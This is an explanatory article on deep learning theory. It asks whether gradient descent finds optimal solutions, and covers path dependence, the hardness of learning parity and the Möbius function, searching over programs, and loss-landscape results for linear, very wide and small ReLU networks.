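# Whether neural network training reaches optimal solutions: learnability and path dependence

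## What it means for training to reach an optimal solution

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in data as numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph or a coded piece of text, passes them through a series of layers, and outputs a prediction. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple non-linear function called the activation. Without the activation, any number of layers would collapse into one linear formula, as Zhao explains in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory.

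Training is the search for weights that give good predictions. One question is whether this search finds the best solution the network could represent. Another is whether it would reach the same solution if it were run again slightly differently. These questions are easy to confuse, and both depend on what counts as "best" and "the same solution".

### One step of gradient descent

A small network has one input x and two weights, w₁ and w₂, and computes w₂ · max(0, w₁x). The max is a common activation called the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The only training example has input 2 and correct answer 6. The loss, which training is meant to reduce, is half the squared difference between the output and the correct answer. With both weights at 1, the output is 2, which is 4 too low, so the loss is 8.

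The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. Here both slopes are −8, which means that raising either weight by a tiny amount lowers the loss by about eight times that amount. Gradient descent then applies one rule to every weight:

new weight = old weight − η × slope

The learning rate η sets the step size. With η = 0.05, both weights move from 1 to 1.4, the output becomes 3.92, and the loss drops from 8 to 2.16. A second step brings the loss to about 0.04, and after a few more the weights settle near 1.73, where their product is 3 and the loss is zero.

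Real networks can have billions of weights or more, and the loss is an average over a large training set, but the same rule applies. Bottou and Bousquet's *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* describes its two basic versions. Plain gradient descent averages the slopes over all the examples before each move. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves after each randomly drawn example, though in practice people use a small batch.

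Zero is the lowest loss this small network can reach, so the weights near 1.73 are a global minimum. So is any other positive pair whose product is 3, such as 1 and 3. The network computes the same function with all these pairs, so different weights in two trained networks don't necessarily mean that the networks compute different functions.

If training instead starts with w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1, the activation receives −2 and returns 0. The output is 0, the loss is 18, and no small change to either weight alters that. Both slopes are zero, so training never leaves this flat local minimum, even though other weights in the same network give a perfect solution.

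If both weights are exactly 0, the loss is again 18 and the slopes are again zero, but raising both weights to 0.1 lowers the loss to 17.88, while setting w₁ to 0.1 and w₂ to −0.1 raises it to 18.12. A point where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others is called a saddle point. A training run that starts near a saddle point usually moves away from it, but this may take a long time.

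So the starting point can decide the outcome even with two weights and one example. LMU Munich's lecture slides *Optimization in Machine Learning* make the same point about gradient descent in general, that small differences in the start or the step size can lead to very different minima. Rumelhart and colleagues, who popularised the method for multilayer networks, knew they had no guarantee that it would reach a solution. *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (2026) quotes their verdict from some forty years ago that in practice the procedure "leads to solutions in virtually every case". Much of the theory since then has been an attempt to establish when training reaches a solution and what sort of solution it reaches.

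### Three meanings of "optimal"

Suppose a network has to add two digits, and its training set holds 60 of the 100 possible pairs. It could learn a lookup table that stores the 60 answers and outputs 0 for every other pair, or it could learn the rule for addition. Both solutions get every training example right, so both have a training loss of zero and are equally good if optimal means *lowest training loss*.

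The rule gets all of the other 40 pairs right, while the table gets them all wrong, so the rule is the better solution if optimal means *lowest error on new data*.

If the missing 40 pairs are added to the training set, the table also gets every pair of digits right, since none is new any more. But a table would need 10,000 entries for two-digit numbers and a million for three-digit numbers, whereas the schoolbook method of adding column by column and carrying reuses one small procedure at any length. The remaining meaning of optimal, *the best algorithm the architecture can hold*, distinguishes between these methods, but it requires a standard for what counts as best. For arithmetic, a natural choice is to require correct answers on every input the network can read, and among correct methods to prefer the one that needs fewer parts or steps. For a game, the standard would be perfect play.

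The first two meanings can also differ in the other direction, because fully minimising the training loss isn't always the best use of computing time. The training loss is only an estimate of the error on new data, and Bottou and Bousquet argue that there is little point in minimising it more precisely than it estimates that error. To bring the training loss within ρ of its minimum, gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to log(1/ρ), and each step reads the whole training set. SGD needs a number proportional to 1/ρ, which is far more when ρ is small, but each step reads only one example. In their analysis, when computing time is the limit, SGD minimises the training loss poorly but reaches a lower error on new data than gradient descent. Their proof assumes a convex loss, roughly one shaped like a single bowl, and neural network losses aren't convex, but it still shows that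 failing to reach the minimum isn't necessarily a flaw in training.

### What the architecture, the data and the optimiser each contribute

The error a trained network makes beyond that of an ideal predictor has three parts, which *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls approximation error, statistical error and optimisation error.

Some invented numbers make the split concrete. Suppose the labels are noisy, so that even an ideal predictor errs on 2% of new cases. The best setting of this network's weights errs on 3%. The setting with the lowest training loss errs on 7%. The setting that training actually returned errs on 12%. The network is then 10 points worse than the ideal:

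- 1 point is approximation error: no setting of the weights does better than 3%.
- 4 points are statistical error: the sample pointed to the wrong setting.
- 5 points are optimisation error: the optimiser did not find the setting that the sample pointed to.

Bottou and Bousquet wrote the split in this form when they added the optimisation term to an older two-part version. Their optimisation term can be negative, since a run that stops short of the minimum may happen to do better on new data. Jiao and colleagues instead measure optimisation error on the training loss, where it can't be negative. They prove that, on average, the excess error is at most the sum of the approximation error, twice the largest gap between training loss and true loss for any network in the family, and the optimisation error.

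Learnability here concerns optimisation. A function is representable if some setting of the weights computes it, and learnable if a given training method reaches such a setting with feasible amounts of data and computation. Many papers prove what networks can represent, and the careful ones state the limits of their results. *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (2026) proves that networks of a certain size can produce shapes of any given complexity, but notes that gradient descent may not consistently reach them and that a network can typically learn fewer functions from its starting weights than it can express. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, make the stronger claim that gradient descent provably cannot learn some functions in any reasonable number of steps, even though networks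 can express them perfectly.

Much of the theory leaves out the optimisation error. Of the three kinds of analysis that Jiao and colleagues review, two set it to zero. The third covers all three errors, but for a network made of many small subnetworks side by side, trained with a modified form of gradient descent.

Zero optimisation error also doesn't determine which solution a network has found, because several functions can share the lowest training loss. Bottou and Bousquet assume, for simplicity, that only one function does, but the lookup table and the addition rule both have zero optimisation error on the 60 examples. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes this as normal in training, with infinitely many functions that match the data but differ elsewhere, and inductive bias determining which one the network learns. Inductive bias means whatever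 makes training prefer one fitting function to another, including the architecture, the optimiser and the order of the data.

### Path dependence

The history of a training run may determine which solution it reaches. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process. They were interested in whether AI systems end up with the goals their developers intended, but the concept applies to any neural network.

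The basic mechanism is that training steps do not commute. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) describes this in general terms: step A followed by step B can lead to a different result from B followed by A. In the two-weight network, let A be a step on the example above (input 2, answer 6) and B a step on a second example (input 1, answer 1). If both weights start at 1, A moves them to 1.4 and B then moves them back to about 1.33. In the other order, B changes nothing because the output for input 1 is already correct, and A then moves both weights to 1.4.

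Whether differences caused by the order of the data last depends on the shape of the loss. If the loss is a bowl with one lowest point, training eventually reaches that point whatever the order. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) notes that with the non-convex losses of neural networks, the order can determine which basin the run settles in. Many optimisers also keep running averages of past gradients, so the next update depends on earlier steps as well as on the current weights and batch.

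Path dependence is a cluster of properties, which Hebbar and Hubinger list separately. The simplest is variance across runs, which is how much the results differ, in behaviour or internal workings, when training is repeated with different seeds. The seed fixes the random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. A closely related property is sensitivity to the setup, which is how much models differ when two laboratories follow broadly the same recipe with different implementation details.

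If training runs do differ, they may differ by degrees or fall into distinct clusters. In one of the post's hypothetical examples, a language model might store the fact that apples are red in one of two very different places, but never anywhere in between. Such clusters may also be stable, meaning that a small nudge towards the other arrangement fades with further training, but a strong enough push moves the network to that arrangement, where it stays.

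Another question is whether circuits that form early remain in the finished model or better ones replace them late in training. Circuits are the parts of a network that carry out identifiable steps of its computation. If the early circuits remain, researchers can learn a lot about the final model by inspecting the network halfway through training; otherwise, they may learn very little.

Path dependence also affects whether anyone can predict the outcome of training without following it step by step. If path dependence is low, there might be a fixed standard for comparing finished solutions, for example that training favours the circuit with the fewest components. If it is high, predicting the outcome requires working out what forms in the first tenth of training, then what forms in the next tenth given what is already there, and so on to the end.

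Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that these properties go together but say they have no proof. A possible counterexample is a network whose circuits form early, never change, and come out the same for every seed. Its early circuits survive, as in their picture of high path dependence, but its runs agree, as in their picture of low path dependence. In a comment on the post, Robert Kirk doubted that there is one answer for all of machine learning and suggested asking about each training process separately, and Hubinger agreed. Kirk also pointed out that two runs that behave differently are enough to show path dependence, whereas showing its absence would require establishing that two models are equivalent on practically all inputs.

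### Why agreement between seeds does not rule out steering

Variance across seeds does not fully measure path dependence. A hundred seeds can give a hundred equivalent models even when the path matters, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose a network with two inputs and no activation computes u·x₁ + v·x₂. Its only training example is (2, 2) with answer 6, so the two inputs are always equal in training, as if an object's colour and shape always went together. Any weights with u + v = 3 give zero loss. If every run starts with both weights very close to 0, the loss has the same slope in u and v at every step, so the weights rise by the same amount and finish at about 1.5 each, whatever the seed. The runs therefore agree even on an input unlike the training example, such as (2, 0), for which they all output about 3.

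If the second input is set to zero for the first part of training, only u can reduce the loss, so u climbs to 3 while v stays near 0. Restoring the second input then changes almost nothing, because the loss is already zero or close to it and there is almost no gradient to move the weights. This network fits the training data as well as the others do, but it outputs 6 for (2, 0), twice what they output. Comparing networks trained from different seeds would never have revealed this solution.

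A commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post made the general argument with deliberately extreme figures. If all but one in 10¹⁵ random starts led to the same end state, picking out the exception would take about 50 bits of selection, or fifty yes-or-no choices, because 2⁵⁰ is roughly 10¹⁵. A simple deliberate change to the first steps of training can supply that much selection without relying on chance to produce the unusual starting point.

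The commenter's opponent, who had been ready to bet on "basically no path dependence", accepted this and objected only to the name, since he would not call a process path-dependent if the path makes no difference across the runs that actually occur. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but the two quantities have different uses. Variance across seeds indicates how well one trained model can stand in for another from the same recipe. Steerability is how much someone could change the outcome by deliberately interfering with training, and it can only be measured by interfering.

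## Parity: a function networks can represent but gradient descent cannot efficiently find

Parity is the standard example of a function that a network can represent but that is hard to learn with gradient descent. The input is a string of n bits, and the label is whether a hidden subset of those bits contains an even or odd number of ones. If the subset is bits 1, 3 and 4, the input 10110 has three ones there, so its label is "odd". The learner is given random strings with their labels and has to predict the labels of new strings.

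Knowing only some of the relevant bits does not help predict parity, since flipping any one of them flips the label. Someone who knows nine of ten relevant bits predicts no better than a coin toss, because the tenth bit reverses half of the answers. In most tasks, partial knowledge helps. For example, a network that recognises cats by their ears alone already beats chance and can improve from there.

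### A small network that computes parity

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, give a construction with one hidden layer. Every hidden unit has weight 1 on the relevant bits and 0 on the others, so it receives the number s of relevant ones. Three units together form a "tent" around an even number m:

max(0, s − m + ½) − 2 · max(0, s − m) + max(0, s − m − ½)

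This equals ½ when s = m and 0 at every other whole number. Adding one tent for each even number from 0 to n gives ½ for every even count and 0 for every odd count. For 40 bits this takes 21 tents, or 63 hidden units, which is a tiny network by modern standards.

The approximation error is therefore zero, whichever bits matter. The same network can represent the parity of any of the 2⁴⁰ possible subsets of 40 bits, depending on which weights are 1 and which are 0, and training has to find the right setting.

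### Why the gradient barely depends on the answer

The mathematics is simpler if we write a one as −1 and a zero as +1. Parity is then the product of the relevant bits, which is +1 when the number of ones is even and −1 when it is odd.

When two parities are multiplied, every bit they share cancels, because its square is 1. For example, the parity of bits 1 and 2 times the parity of bits 1 and 3 is x₂x₃, which is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, so its average is zero. The product also averages zero for any other two different subsets, which means the parities are orthogonal. A guess with one wrong bit therefore matches the true parity on exactly half of all inputs, the same as a guess with every bit wrong.

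Now let p(x) be the network's output, h(x) the correct label, and g(x) the rate at which the output changes as one particular weight increases. If the loss is half the squared difference between output and label, averaged over all inputs, then

slope = average of p(x)g(x) − average of h(x)g(x)

The first average doesn't involve the label, so it is the same for every hidden subset. Only the average of h(x)g(x), which is the correlation between g and the right parity, depends on the subset.

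But g can't correlate strongly with many parities at once. By a version of Pythagoras's theorem, its squared correlations with all 2ⁿ parities add up to at most the average of g(x)². If the hidden subset is random, g's squared correlation with the right parity is therefore on average at most 2⁻ⁿ times the average of g(x)². Summing over all the weights gives the same factor of 2⁻ⁿ for the whole gradient. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove this for the squared loss and for a broad family of classification losses, whatever the architecture.

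For n = 40, 2ⁿ is about 1.1 trillion. The informative part of the gradient shrinks with the square root of this number, so it is typically about a millionth the size of the gradient from a single example. SGD estimates the gradient from a batch, and its sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the batch size. Reducing the error to that size takes about a trillion examples, roughly as many as there are subsets to try. At n = 60, the informative part is about a billionth, and single-precision arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, could lose it to rounding even with unlimited data.

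Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained a network on random parities, using one hidden layer of 10n units, several times more than the task requires. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n grew, and at around n = 30 the network did no better than guessing in any reasonable time. The task is hard because the subset is unknown. If the designer knows that all the bits matter, a suitable recurrent network can solve it.

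### From Kearns's theorem to noisy gradient descent

The theory behind this predates deep learning. Michael Kearns studied learners that have no access to individual examples and can only make statistical queries. Each query returns the average of some bounded quantity over the data, accurate to within a set tolerance. He proved that no such learner can efficiently learn the class of all parities, a theorem Furman and colleagues restate. The theorem applies to gradient descent on the full data set when the gradients are only approximate, because each gradient is an average over the data.

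Suppose the tolerance is 0.001. By the Pythagoras argument, a query correlates by more than 0.001 with at most a million parities. The same default answer is accurate enough for all the others. So each query eliminates at most a million of the 1.1 trillion subsets of 40 bits, and the learner may need about a million queries. Each additional bit doubles the number of queries.

Kearns's theorem allows worst-case errors in the answers. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves a version in which the errors are only random noise added to the weights at each step. The proof compares training on the real labels with training on labels chosen by coin flip. The two gradients differ so little that a tiny amount of noise hides the difference, and both runs end with nearly the same distribution of weights. Since a network can't learn parity from random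 labels, the network trained on the real labels hasn't learned it either.

For networks of polynomial size, the theorem rules out reaching an accuracy of even ½ + 2^(−n/10) in fewer than 2^(n/10) training steps if the noise has a variance of at least 2^(−n/10) and the learning rate and gradients stay within similarly loose limits. The theorem holds only when n is "sufficiently large", and it would be weak for small n even if it did hold, because 2^(n/10) is only 16 steps when n = 40, compared with over a trillion when n = 400.

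### Sparse parity and progress behind a flat loss

The search is smaller if only k of the n bits matter. There are 19,600 ways to choose 3 bits from 50, and about 10.3 billion ways to choose 10. For fixed k, the number of possible subsets grows like nᵏ, as does the statistical-query bound.

The bottleneck is the computation needed to find the correct subset, not the amount of data. A wrong subset has only a 50% chance of predicting each random example correctly, so 50 examples would almost certainly rule out all but one of the 10.3 billion candidates.

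In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested how close ordinary training comes to this limit. They trained many kinds of network on inputs of n = 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which k = 2, 3 or 4 mattered, and varied the loss, the starting weights and the batch size, which ranged from 1 to 1,024. With the best of four learning rates, SGD reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs for every combination in their main set. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k, although the networks were not designed to exploit the fact that few bits mattered.

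In most of these runs the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. The evidence suggests that SGD was not searching at random for the right bits during the plateau. A random search would sometimes succeed early, but in a million runs Barak and colleagues saw none finish far ahead of the rest. Extra width stopped speeding up training once networks were very wide, whereas a random search would keep getting faster with more parallel guesses. Runs with the same starting weights but different batches took similar times, so the starting weights largely determined how long the plateau lasted.

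A single ReLU neuron with all its weights at 1 shows where the progress comes from. If the loss rewards agreement between output and label, then apart from its sign, the gradient for weight i is the average of the label times xᵢ over the inputs, counting only those whose bits have a positive sum. Multiplying the label by xᵢ gives a parity of k − 1 bits if bit i is relevant, because that bit cancels, and a parity of k + 1 bits if it is irrelevant. Whether the sum is positive is a majority vote, which correlates more strongly with parities of fewer bits, so the gradient is larger in magnitude for relevant bits.

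For 51 bits of which 4 matter, the paper's formula gives slopes of about 0.0011 for the relevant weights and 0.00007 for the irrelevant ones. The relevant weights therefore start moving about 16 times as fast, but a batch needs over 400,000 examples for its sampling error to be as small as the difference between the two slopes. Small batches also work in practice, presumably because their errors average out over many steps, but Barak and colleagues could prove this only for a simplified network.

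That simplified network multiplies together k weighted sums, each over its own group of inputs. The slope for each relevant weight is the product of the other relevant weights. With k = 3, the slope is 0.01 when all three relevant weights are at 0.1, and 0.25 when they reach 0.5. Because the slope rises as the weights grow, growth is slow for most of the run and fast at the end. For large n and k of at least 3, the error is provably 49% or more for almost all of the training time. In ordinary networks, too, the largest distance any weight had moved from its starting value rose steadily while the loss stayed flat.

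So a flat loss doesn't mean that training has failed. Training longer only helps for small k, though, because nᵏ is already about 10¹⁷ with 10 relevant bits out of 50. The experiments also covered only small problems, and the exponent got worse as n increased.

### Related functions that gradient descent learns

Parity is hard for gradient descent because learning only some of the relevant bits doesn't improve the network's predictions. Adding easier terms to a parity such as x₁x₂x₃ lets the network learn one bit at a time. In the real-valued target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, bit 1 correlates with the target by itself, so gradient descent learns it at once. When x₁ = 1, the target is 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, which correlates with bit 2, and when x₁ = −1 the correlation is equally strong but negative. A network that already responds to bit 1 can therefore find bit 2, and then bit 3.

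Functions with this structure have the staircase property. Finding a ten-step staircase among 50 bits takes ten small searches, with 50 candidates for the first bit, 49 for the second, and so on, for a total of 455. Finding the ten bits of a parity function takes a single search among 10.3 billion possible sets of ten.

Leap complexity generalises the idea. It is the largest number of new bits that the learner must discover at once when the terms are learned in the most favourable order. It is 1 for a staircase, 3 for x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, and 10 for a parity of ten bits. Emmanuel Abbe and co-workers relate it to how training moves from one saddle point to the next. Furman and colleagues point out that these predictions cover only particular families of functions.

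Changing the input distribution can also make the relevant bits easier to identify. Suppose each bit is +1 with probability 90%, so that its average is 0.8, and ten bits are relevant. The label then has a covariance of 0.8⁹ × (1 − 0.8²), or about 0.048, with each relevant bit and zero with each irrelevant one. A few thousand examples are enough to detect this difference. If each bit is equally likely to take either value, the covariance is zero for every bit. A curriculum can therefore start with skewed inputs and move to evenly random ones once the network has found the relevant bits.

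Some positive results rely on more convenient inputs than equally skewed bits, which can be generated without knowing which bits matter. Barak and colleagues describe work by Daniely and Malach in which the relevant bits always share the same value, which leaks information about the answer.

*The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the weak-gradient result to any class of functions that is almost pairwise independent, meaning roughly that knowing the label of one input gives almost no information about the label of another. The result holds unless someone carefully tunes the input distribution. A learner without favourable inputs can sometimes make them from the examples it has. Recent attacks do this for learning with errors, a problem about noisy linear equations that underlies some encryption schemes.

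A third remedy is to supply labels for the intermediate steps. If the training data also contain the product of the first two relevant bits, then of the first three, and so on, each step is only a two-bit parity. The first step uses one of only 1,225 possible pairs among 50 bits, and each later step combines the previous result with one more bit.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested whether intermediate labels help a network learn parity from images. Each input consisted of k small pictures of a sloping line, and the final label was the parity of the slopes. They trained one network on the final label alone, and another with the slope of each line as an extra label. The second network's advantage grew rapidly as k increased, even though it trained for 2,500 steps and the first for 20,000. On the larger problems, the first network made no progress. Using extra labels this way requires someone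 to know what the intermediate steps are.

### Algorithms that do better, and what the theorems leave open

Some algorithms can learn parity efficiently. If the input 110 is labelled "odd", exactly one of bits 1 and 2 is relevant. If 011 is also odd, exactly one of bits 2 and 3 is relevant. If 010 is even, bit 2 is irrelevant, so bits 1 and 3 are relevant. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations, does this systematically. For 50 bits, it needs slightly more than 50 examples and on the order of 50³ = 125,000 elementary operations.

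Gaussian elimination needs clean labels, however, because a few wrong ones make the equations contradict each other. Researchers believe that with even slight noise, the number of steps any algorithm needs to learn sparse parity grows as n raised to a power proportional to k, and several cryptographic schemes rely on this assumption. Barak and colleagues' networks still learned with noisy labels. SGD may therefore be close to the best algorithm for noisy sparse parity, even though it is far from the best when the labels are clean.

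Some forms of SGD can still learn parity. Abbe and Sandon proved that SGD with one example per step can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination, even with a little noise. The network must start from carefully designed weights that make each update store information about an example and later updates carry out the algorithm's computation. This works because the gradient from a single example contains details that averaging over many examples would blur. The result is theoretical, and nobody would train a network this way in practice.

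In *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) showed how averaging gradients over a batch limits what SGD can learn. Let b be the batch size and ρ the step to which gradients are rounded, with gradient entries between −1 and 1. If bρ is below 1/8, SGD on a suitable model can imitate any learner that works from examples. For a batch of 256, this requires a rounding step finer than 1/2,048. If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², SGD can do no more than a statistical-query learner.

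Ordinary 32-bit training is easily precise enough for the first case, so Kearns's theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. Ordinary SGD seems to fail on large parities because it starts from random weights in a standard architecture, but this is harder to prove. Abbe and Sandon conjectured that training fails, even without noise, whenever the target has a negligible correlation with the functions that randomly initialised networks compute. The experiments fit the conjecture but don't establish it.

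Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 that deciding whether a network with just two hidden units can fit a given data set is NP-complete. Abbe and colleagues add that finding the best weights remains NP-hard even if such a network produced the labels. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect, no efficient algorithm can solve either problem for every data set. But these results concern worst-case data sets and fitting them with that exact network. A larger network might fit the same data easily. The parity results, by contrast, cover random inputs, nearly all subsets and every architecture, but only certain training methods.

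A related but broader argument comes from cryptography. Networks of moderate size can represent any function that a computer can evaluate efficiently. A training method that always found the global minimum would therefore learn all such functions from a reasonable amount of data, including those that cryptographers design to be unpredictable. So if secure cryptography exists, no efficient training method always reaches the global minimum.

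### The Möbius function

Parities also occur in less artificial problems, such as the winning strategy for the game of Nim. Another example is the Möbius function μ(n) from number theory, which is 0 if a square larger than 1 divides n. Otherwise it is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. So μ(12) = 0, μ(6) = 1 and μ(30) = −1.

Pozdnyakov (2026), in *On (Not) Learning the Möbius Function*, proved that noisy gradient descent fails to train a fully connected network, of any depth and width and with random starting weights, to compute the Möbius function. The network receives each number either as its remainders after division by d different primes or as its d digits in a prime base, with every remainder or digit coded as a point on a circle. If the number of steps, the gradient clipping limit and the inverse of the noise level grow at most polynomially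 with d, the probability that the trained network beats a constant output of zero by a meaningful margin shrinks faster than any inverse power of d.

The parity theorems apply to a random member of a large class of functions, so the proof uses symmetry to extend their reasoning to one fixed function, the Möbius function. Rotating the circles on which the digits lie turns the Möbius function into a family of functions. A fully connected network with random starting weights has no preferred orientation, so it performs equally well on every member of the family, and failure on average over the family implies failure on the original. The rest of the proof uses number theory to show that the Möbius function barely correlates with any of the basic wave patterns that the digits or remainders of its input can form.

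Experiments by Lowry-Duda agree with the theorem. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, learned to predict better than chance whether a number has a square factor from its remainders, but struggled to beat chance at predicting the sign of μ(n). Divisibility by small primes gives some information about square factors but apparently almost none about the sign.

Pozdnyakov lists ways around the theorem, including a different encoding of the numbers and a network without the rotational symmetry. A transformer that learns its own encoding and trains with ordinary SGD already falls outside the theorem's assumptions, though he expects it to fail too. The comparison with parity is also limited. No known algorithm computes μ(n) efficiently for large n, because doing so seems to require factoring n. It is therefore unknown whether a small network could represent μ(n) at all,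 whereas 63 hidden units are enough for parity.

### Searching for programs instead of weights

Parity has a very short description as a computer program, and so do many other functions that gradient descent finds hard. That suggests searching through programs directly. If some program of L characters from an alphabet of size A computes the target, then the first program that fits m random examples has, with probability at least 1 − δ, an error of at most

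(L · log A + log(2L²/δ)) / m

For ten characters from an alphabet of 128 and δ = 0.05, this is about 57/m, so a thousand examples guarantee an error below 6%. But there are about 10²¹ such strings to try.

In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) use a language model to propose the candidate programs, based on part of the labelled data. A separate procedure runs each program on held-out examples and keeps the best. In one logged search for a rule that recognises primes, the model first proposed simple tests on the digits, then tests on remainders, and finally the Miller–Rabin primality test, which matched every label.

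The method often recovered the exact rule from 200 labelled examples on tasks that included variants of parity, palindromes and primality. Many of its programs also worked on inputs far longer than those in the data. Singhal and colleagues trained transformers with SGD on the same tasks, and these commonly fitted the training examples but didn't generalise reliably. They reached a low training loss through something closer to the previous section's lookup table than to the rule.

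Their theoretical explanation for why SGD fails is weaker than the experiments. They prove that a form of SGD which updates one weight at a time, using each example's slope rounded to b bits, needs at least on the order of √N/2ᵇ examples, where N is the number of possible subsets. For ten relevant bits out of 50, √N is about 101,000. Ignoring constant factors, the bound is around 400 examples with 8-bit slopes. With 32-bit slopes it is far below one, so it rules out nothing.

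The comparison is also uneven. The language model's training data almost certainly included parity and the Miller–Rabin test, while the transformers were trained from scratch on only 200 examples, and SGD does badly on such tasks with so little data. But familiarity with parity only narrows the search to the right family of functions. If ten random bits out of 50 matter, the program has to list those ten, and the model must still work out from the data which of the 10.3 billion possible lists is right.

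## Loss landscapes: when gradient descent has a way down, and when it is too flat

A network with 63 hidden units can compute the parity of 40 bits, so when training such a network on this task fails, a good solution exists but gradient descent doesn't reach it. Researchers often picture the loss as the height of a landscape, with one horizontal direction for each weight. Gradient descent moves downhill and could get stuck in a local minimum, a pit whose bottom is higher than the lowest point in the landscape. It could also reach ground so flat that it hardly moves, even though there is a way down.

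For a long time, pits were the main suspect. The best evidence against them comes from simplified networks that provably have none.

### Deep linear networks

Without its activations, a network is a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by one matrix of weights after another. The smallest example has one input and two weights and computes w₂w₁x. If the correct answer for x = 1 is 1, the loss is ½(1 − w₁w₂)². The loss is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but ½ at (0, 0), halfway between them, so the surface isn't a bowl. But (0, 0) is only a saddle point, as it was in the two-weight ReLU network, and every other point with zero slope is a global minimum.

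According to Furman and colleagues, Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that two-layer linear networks have no bad local minima, and Kawaguchi extended the result to linear networks of any depth and width. Kawaguchi's *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) proves that, with squared loss and some mild conditions on the data, every local minimum is global and every other point with zero gradient is a saddle point.

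However, a chain of matrices can only compute a linear function. For the parity of two bits, with labels 0, 1, 1 and 0, the best linear function outputs ½ for all four inputs. Gradient descent can reach this global minimum without learning anything about parity. The theorem also gives no upper bound on how long the descent takes.

### Very wide networks

In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, Du and colleagues (2018) studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU activations and random starting weights, trained on the squared loss with a small enough learning rate. They proved that if the layer is wide enough and no two training inputs are multiples of each other, the training loss very probably falls to zero, shrinking by at least a fixed factor at each step. The width their proof needs grows with the sixth power of the number of examples. For 1,000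 examples, that is 10¹⁸ hidden units, before counting other factors.

Width helps gradient descent because each weight has to move very little. Suppose a hidden layer has m units and the slope of the output with respect to each weight is about 1/√m. Moving m weights by 1/√m each can then raise the output by 1, since m × 1/√m × 1/√m = 1. With 10,000 units, each weight moves by only 0.01. The slopes therefore stay almost constant during training, so the output is nearly a linear function of the weights and the squared loss is close to a bowl.

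The neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018, makes this precise. For two inputs x and x′, it is

K(x, x′) = sum over all weights of (slope of the output at x) × (slope of the output at x′)

K(x, x′) measures how much a training step that corrects the output at x′ also changes the output at x. Suppose two training examples each have K = 1 with themselves and K = 0.5 with each other. If both outputs are too high by the same amount, each correction also reduces the other error, and the errors shrink at rate 1.5. If one is too high and the other equally too low, the corrections partly cancel, and the errors shrink at rate 0.5. Any other pair of errors is a combination of these two cases, so all errors vanish. With more examples, training still succeeds as long as none of the rates is zero, which Du and colleagues' condition on the inputs guarantees.

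This argument holds for any labels. A sufficiently wide network will fit 1,000 random strings whether they are labelled by parity or by coin tosses. We therefore can't infer from zero training loss which function the network computes on other strings.

If the kernel stays fixed and the network's output starts at zero, its prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of the kernel values, which measure similarity, between that input and the training examples. These similarities don't help with parity, because the most similar strings, those that differ in one relevant bit, have opposite labels. Furman and colleagues add that a kernel predictor has one term per training example, so it takes about as much work to run as to learn. Kernel methods therefore can't reproduce the case of interest, a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to learn. Networks of ordinary width can behave differently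 because their weights move far enough during training to change the kernel.

### Local minima in small ReLU networks

Networks with fewer hidden units can have bad local minima, as Safran and Shamir (2018) showed in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*. They studied a student network learning to match a fixed teacher network of the same size on random inputs, so a perfect solution always exists. They proved, with computer assistance, that bad local minima can occur with 6 to 20 hidden units, even when the teacher's weight vectors are all at right angles to each other. In their experiments, students often ended in such minima, and more often in larger networks, but giving the student slightly more units than the teacher made this much rarer.

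How often students fail also depends on the teacher. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, compared teachers with 2 to 16 hidden units and the same range of inputs. They trained many students from different seeds and counted a run as successful if its loss fell below 10⁻¹⁸. The teachers came from three groups:

- In the *maximally dissimilar* group, the units' weight vectors point in directions as different as possible, and half of the units add to the output while the other half subtract from it.
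- In the *standard* group, which most theoretical studies use, the weight vectors are random and each unit randomly adds or subtracts.
- In the *minimally dissimilar* group, all the weight vectors lie within a narrow cone and all the units add to the output.

In almost every setting, students succeeded most often with maximally dissimilar teachers and least often with minimally dissimilar ones. They succeeded less often when the teacher had more units and more often when there were more inputs. The pattern was similar for two other activation functions. Sandbrink and colleagues also cite earlier work in which some teachers were so hard that students twice as wide rarely matched them, so moderate extra width isn't always enough.

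Students failed by getting stuck in one of two kinds of minima. A ReLU unit outputs zero on one side of a boundary and rises linearly on the other. In what Sandbrink and colleagues call an out-of-bounds minimum, training has pushed a unit's boundary beyond all the data, so the unit is either zero on every example, like the stuck network in the first section, or linear on every example. In an interior minimum, every unit's boundary still passes through the data, but the units have settled in the wrong arrangement.

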